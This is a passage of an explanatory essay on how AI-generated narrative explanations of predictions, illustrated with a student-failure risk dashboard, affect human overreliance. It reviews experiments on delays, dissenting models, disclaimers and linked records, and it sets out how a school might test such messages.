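Suppose the teacher holds an hour-long meeting with every flagged student. At an estimate of 62%, there is a 38% chance that the student would have passed anyway. If a look at the records would reveal this in one such case out of four, looking saves 0.38 × 0.25 × 60 = 5.7 minutes on average. In general, a check is worth making when

$$q \cdot d \cdot L > k$$

Here *q* is the chance that the prediction is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking reveals the error, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *k* is the time and effort checking takes. Opening a list of dates takes a few seconds, so the teacher should do it. Searching three systems for the same dates might take 20 minutes, in which case she could reasonably follow the flag without checking.

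*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people make this kind of trade-off, without calculating it, whenever an AI system advises them. On this account, many explanations failed to reduce blind reliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task unaided. A rival account is that people assume a system is competent simply because it gives an explanation, and examine the explanation only if forced to.

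The paper tested its account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. The usual explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and the path went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50) but not in the smaller ones |
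| Form of the path | Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than highlighting |
| Visibility of the mistake | Nobody followed a wrong suggestion when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus for a correct answer | Overreliance was lower at 50 cents than at one cent |
| Price of an explanation | People gave up more pay for a path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and for highlighting than for written directions |

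Only 15 participants saw the blue path, and the researchers had expected the ordinary path to help in medium mazes too, but it did not. Otherwise the results fit the account well. The result for written directions is the most relevant to narratives. The directions described the same path as the highlighting but did no better than a prediction alone, because readers had to follow them word by word on the maze.

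But unlike a path through a wall, which proves that the suggestion is wrong, a SHAP table can't prove that a student will pass. According to the paper, its explanations were perfect by design, and SHAP values don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right. In the formula above, a better layout lowers *k*, but *d* stays low if the records contain nothing that could contradict the forecast.

### Asking for the reader's judgement first

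Another approach is to make people think before they can follow the model. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first, which they could then revise. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates when the AI had picked the wrong one.

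| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong one | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The delays clearly helped when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Over all the questions, including those the AI got right, participants found the ingredient about as often with a delay (57% of the time) as without one (56%). The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that asking for an answer first works better than the other two.

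Participants rated the designs with a delay as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a developer who chose a design by its ratings could easily choose the one where users miss the most mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether people who enjoy mental effort benefited more. The share who got the whole replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient, so the evidence of unequal benefit is mixed.

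A teacher who knows the student has another reason to answer first. If a form asks for her forecast and one reason for it before showing the 62%, she may write down the hospital stay, which she might overlook after reading the model's reasons.

### A second model that disagrees

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested giving readers an argument against a model's prediction. The 178 participants judged whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Some saw a model's prediction with the words that supported it highlighted. Others also saw a second model's opposite prediction, with its own supporting words.

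People who saw both explanations accepted significantly fewer of the first model's eight wrong predictions. Their accuracy did not change significantly, which suggests that they also rejected more of its 12 right ones. (Rejecting two more of each would leave accuracy the same.) Their agreement with the model fell to about the level of people who worked without AI, so the second explanation may have led them to ignore the model rather than helping them recognise its mistakes. Extra text alone doesn't explain the effect, because people who saw evidence for and against from a single model relied more on its wrong predictions.

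The most useful part of the idea may be that disagreement between the two models can help readers spot wrong predictions. The experiment could not test this, because the models disagreed about every review that participants saw. Across the whole test set, they disagreed about only 10% of reviews. If disagreement were that rare on a school dashboard, a teacher could use it to choose which predictions to check closely.

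This benefit would disappear if the developer deliberately created the disagreement. Reingold and colleagues describe ways to train a second model to oppose the first on any chosen case, and these methods usually work. If a teacher saw an objection beside every prediction, she would learn nothing from the presence of one.

### Asking a language model to object

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should question explanations instead of smoothing them over. It lists seven kinds of prompt, including one for presenting competing explanations and one for describing the conditions under which an explanation might be unreliable. For the invented student, the result might be "A second attribution method ranks her quiz average above her missed submissions."

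Suh and colleagues say this proposal still needs testing. The nearest evidence they cite is an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which groups judging an AI's recommendations found it useful to have a separate language model play devil's advocate. They also cite a study in which 306 people making loan decisions could question a language-model assistant about a prediction. The assistant's persuasive answers led participants to trust wrong predictions. Letting readers ask questions is evidently not enough if the answers always support the model's prediction.

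A language model can invent an objection as easily as a reason, so the sentence about the second attribution method is useful only if the program has run that method and put the result in the prompt. The developer should check that sentence against a table like any other. One of the proposed prompts has the language model ask users who disagree with a prediction whether they have missed some factor. This could lead a teacher who had rightly overruled the 62% because of the hospital stay to change her mind.

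### Disclaimers and highlighted words

A disclaimer is much easier to add. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three changes to GPT-4o's advice in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question first without advice, then again after seeing advice that could be good or bad.

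- The disclaimer told readers to verify the information because the model might not know their full situation. On the logic questions, it was the only change that significantly improved how well people told good advice from bad. It had no such effect for the jars.
- Highlighting marked the words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. On the logic questions, people resisted wrong advice more often, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice. Highlighting also worsened their opinion of the advice.
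- The third version left out the final answer, so readers had to work it out from the reasoning. They resisted bad advice more often on both tasks but took significantly longer.

None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Participants answered 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46% after receiving advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the better of the two answers. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they chose well.

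*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 paper, cites the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That fits most of the results, though the disclaimer did change behaviour on the logic questions. But the typical session lasted under ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. A teacher who reads the same disclaimer under 30 students' names every week will probably stop noticing it.

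In a narrative about a prediction, highlighting the words a language model was least sure of can mislead the reader. The model may split its probability between "fell" and "dropped" while assigning a high probability to an invented cause. The colours would then direct the teacher to a harmless word instead of the invented cause.

### Linking each sentence to its record

For each sentence, a program can store the table row it came from and the records behind that row. "She has missed six submissions" would then link to the six assignments, their due dates and any late work. The teacher can confirm the count in seconds. If all six due dates fall within the student's hospital stay, the teacher can also see that the main reason for the estimate may no longer apply.

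The numbers should stay in the sentence because many readers never open links, as Wintle and colleagues found with definitions of probability words. Links are better for records too long to include, but a school would still have to find out how often its teachers open them.

A link lets readers see where a number came from, but not whether the model depends on it. The misleading sentence about library visits could link to an accurate list of visits, even though the school's model used only submissions. Links, like footnotes, may also reassure readers who never follow them.

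### A warning before the prose

Lukassen and colleagues found that narratives halved how often language-model judges recognised forecasts made from corrupted data. They suggest, but did not test, showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, so that fluent prose can't obscure it.

Ordinary code could produce the warning by comparing each input with the data the model learned from. The simplest rule flags any value outside the range that covers, say, 98% of past cases. With 40 inputs, though, this rule would flag far too many students. If the inputs were independent, the share of ordinary students with at least one flag would be

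$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

Widening the range to cover 99.9% of past cases would reduce this to about 4%, but the program would then miss less extreme errors.

Checking inputs one at a time can also miss unusual combinations. Many of the low winter values in the corrupted electricity data might have been normal in summer, so the program would have to compare January with other Januaries. For a student, nine logins a week and no submissions may each be common, but together they suggest that the submission system has failed.

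A warning that a prediction may be unreliable should state the unusual fact behind it and what the reader can do about it. A teacher who reads "No submissions recorded since 3 March; please check the gradebook" knows what to check, while one who reads only "this prediction may be unreliable" has to guess what is wrong.

### Declining to explain

Sometimes a program should show the estimate and leave out the reasons. Suppose another student has an estimate of 0.22, and his largest SHAP values are +0.012, +0.009 and −0.006. A language model told to explain the three main factors will produce three plausible sentences about factors that barely affected the estimate. Code could instead print "His estimate is 22%, close to the average of 20%. No factor stands out."

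The developer has to decide in advance when to withhold the narrative, for example when every contribution is smaller than two percentage points, when another reasonable baseline changes the main factor, or when the inputs trigger a warning. The last case matters most, because a narrative about corrupted data can make the data seem sensible.

The message should always say why there is no explanation. Otherwise, some teachers will assume the student is fine and others that the program has broken. A strict rule will also leave many students without a narrative, and developers judged by how many explanations they deliver will be tempted to relax it.

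### Two messages about the invented student

Here is a fluent message to her teacher:

> She is at high risk of failing this course. She has fallen behind on assignments, her quiz results have slipped, and a long commute leaves her little time to catch up. Early support could help her get back on track.

A checkable version might appear after the teacher has entered her own forecast. It assumes that the school has checked the model's calibration and computed the SHAP values in percentage points:

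> The dates of her missed submissions are worth checking first. All six fall between 3 and 14 March, and few past students have missed so much in two weeks. The model estimates a 62% chance that she will fail the course, compared with an average estimate of 20%. Of 100 past students with estimates similar to hers, about 62 failed. Her six missed submissions (average two) raise her estimate by 25 points (see dates), and a 14-point fall in her quiz average (average fall one point) raises it by 15 (see quizzes). Her 70-minute commute (average 35) adds 5 points, and her nine logins a week (average five) subtract 3. The model has no record of illness, paid work or anything handed in on paper.

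The fluent message has 42 words and the checkable one has 111, so at 240 words a minute they take about ten seconds and nearly half a minute to read. Entering a forecast and opening the dates might add another minute, so the teacher would spend about 40 more minutes on 30 flagged students. The checkable message is also duller, and she has to take in about twenty numbers. The school has to pay for the calibration check, the links and the code behind the warning.

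The checkable version lets the teacher see at once that the missing work dates from the hospital stay. The fluent message would have pointed her to the same student, but with only a vague idea that the student had fallen behind and an invented reason for it. That may not matter if the teacher is only deciding whether to say hello after class, and the school could shorten the checkable version to its warning, estimate and main factor for such decisions. The full version is worth the 40 minutes it takes when the school is considering moving a student to another class.

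### Testing a system in use

The experiments above used mazes, meals, hotel reviews and logic questions, so a school can't assume the same designs will work for its teachers. It can run its own test using the records of past students whose results are known, with the names removed.

1. Choose one decision, such as whom to invite to a meeting, and write down how costly each kind of mistake is. Decide in advance what result would make the school withdraw the text.
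2. Randomly assign teachers to see the score alone, the score with the fluent message, or the score with the checkable one. If teachers in only one group give their own forecast first, the test can't separate the effect of that step from the effect of the message.
3. Include ordinary cases in which the model was right and others in which it was wrong, in known proportions.
4. Plant errors in some of the texts, such as a reversed sign, a swapped order or an invented cause. Plant others in the data, such as a week of lost submission records, and then rerun the model and the narrator so that the text faithfully describes the bad data. Leave most messages unaltered, so that a teacher who objects to everything gets no credit for it.
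5. Add unusual cases that nobody has tampered with, such as a student who joined in the middle of term.
6. Record each decision, the teacher's confidence in it, the time it took and which records she opened. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* measured the first three in this way, with the timer starting only once the whole explanation was on the screen. A school that cares about workload should include the reading time.
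7. Ask for ratings at the end, and report them separately from the decisions.

The main results should be how often teachers follow correct predictions and how often they follow wrong ones. Bo and colleagues also divide the first rate by the second, but that ratio can mislead on its own. Suppose teachers follow 60% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5. With a new message, they follow 30% and 15%, a ratio of 2. The ratio is higher, but accuracy falls from 60% to 57.5% if half the predictions are correct and each decision has two options.

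When the school plants errors in messages to test whether teachers catch them, it should measure both the share of errors that teachers notice and the share of sound messages that they wrongly reject. It should also compare these rates between teachers who are comfortable with numbers and those who aren't, because an average could hide the fact that a design helps only the first group.

For a test of this kind to have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 35%, the school would need roughly 175 judgements of wrong predictions for each version. If every teacher sees eight such cases, each version needs at least 22 teachers, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A single school would probably have to run the test jointly with other schools.

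The school should repeat the test after a term of ordinary use to see whether teachers still open the dates and read the warnings once they have seen hundreds of messages.
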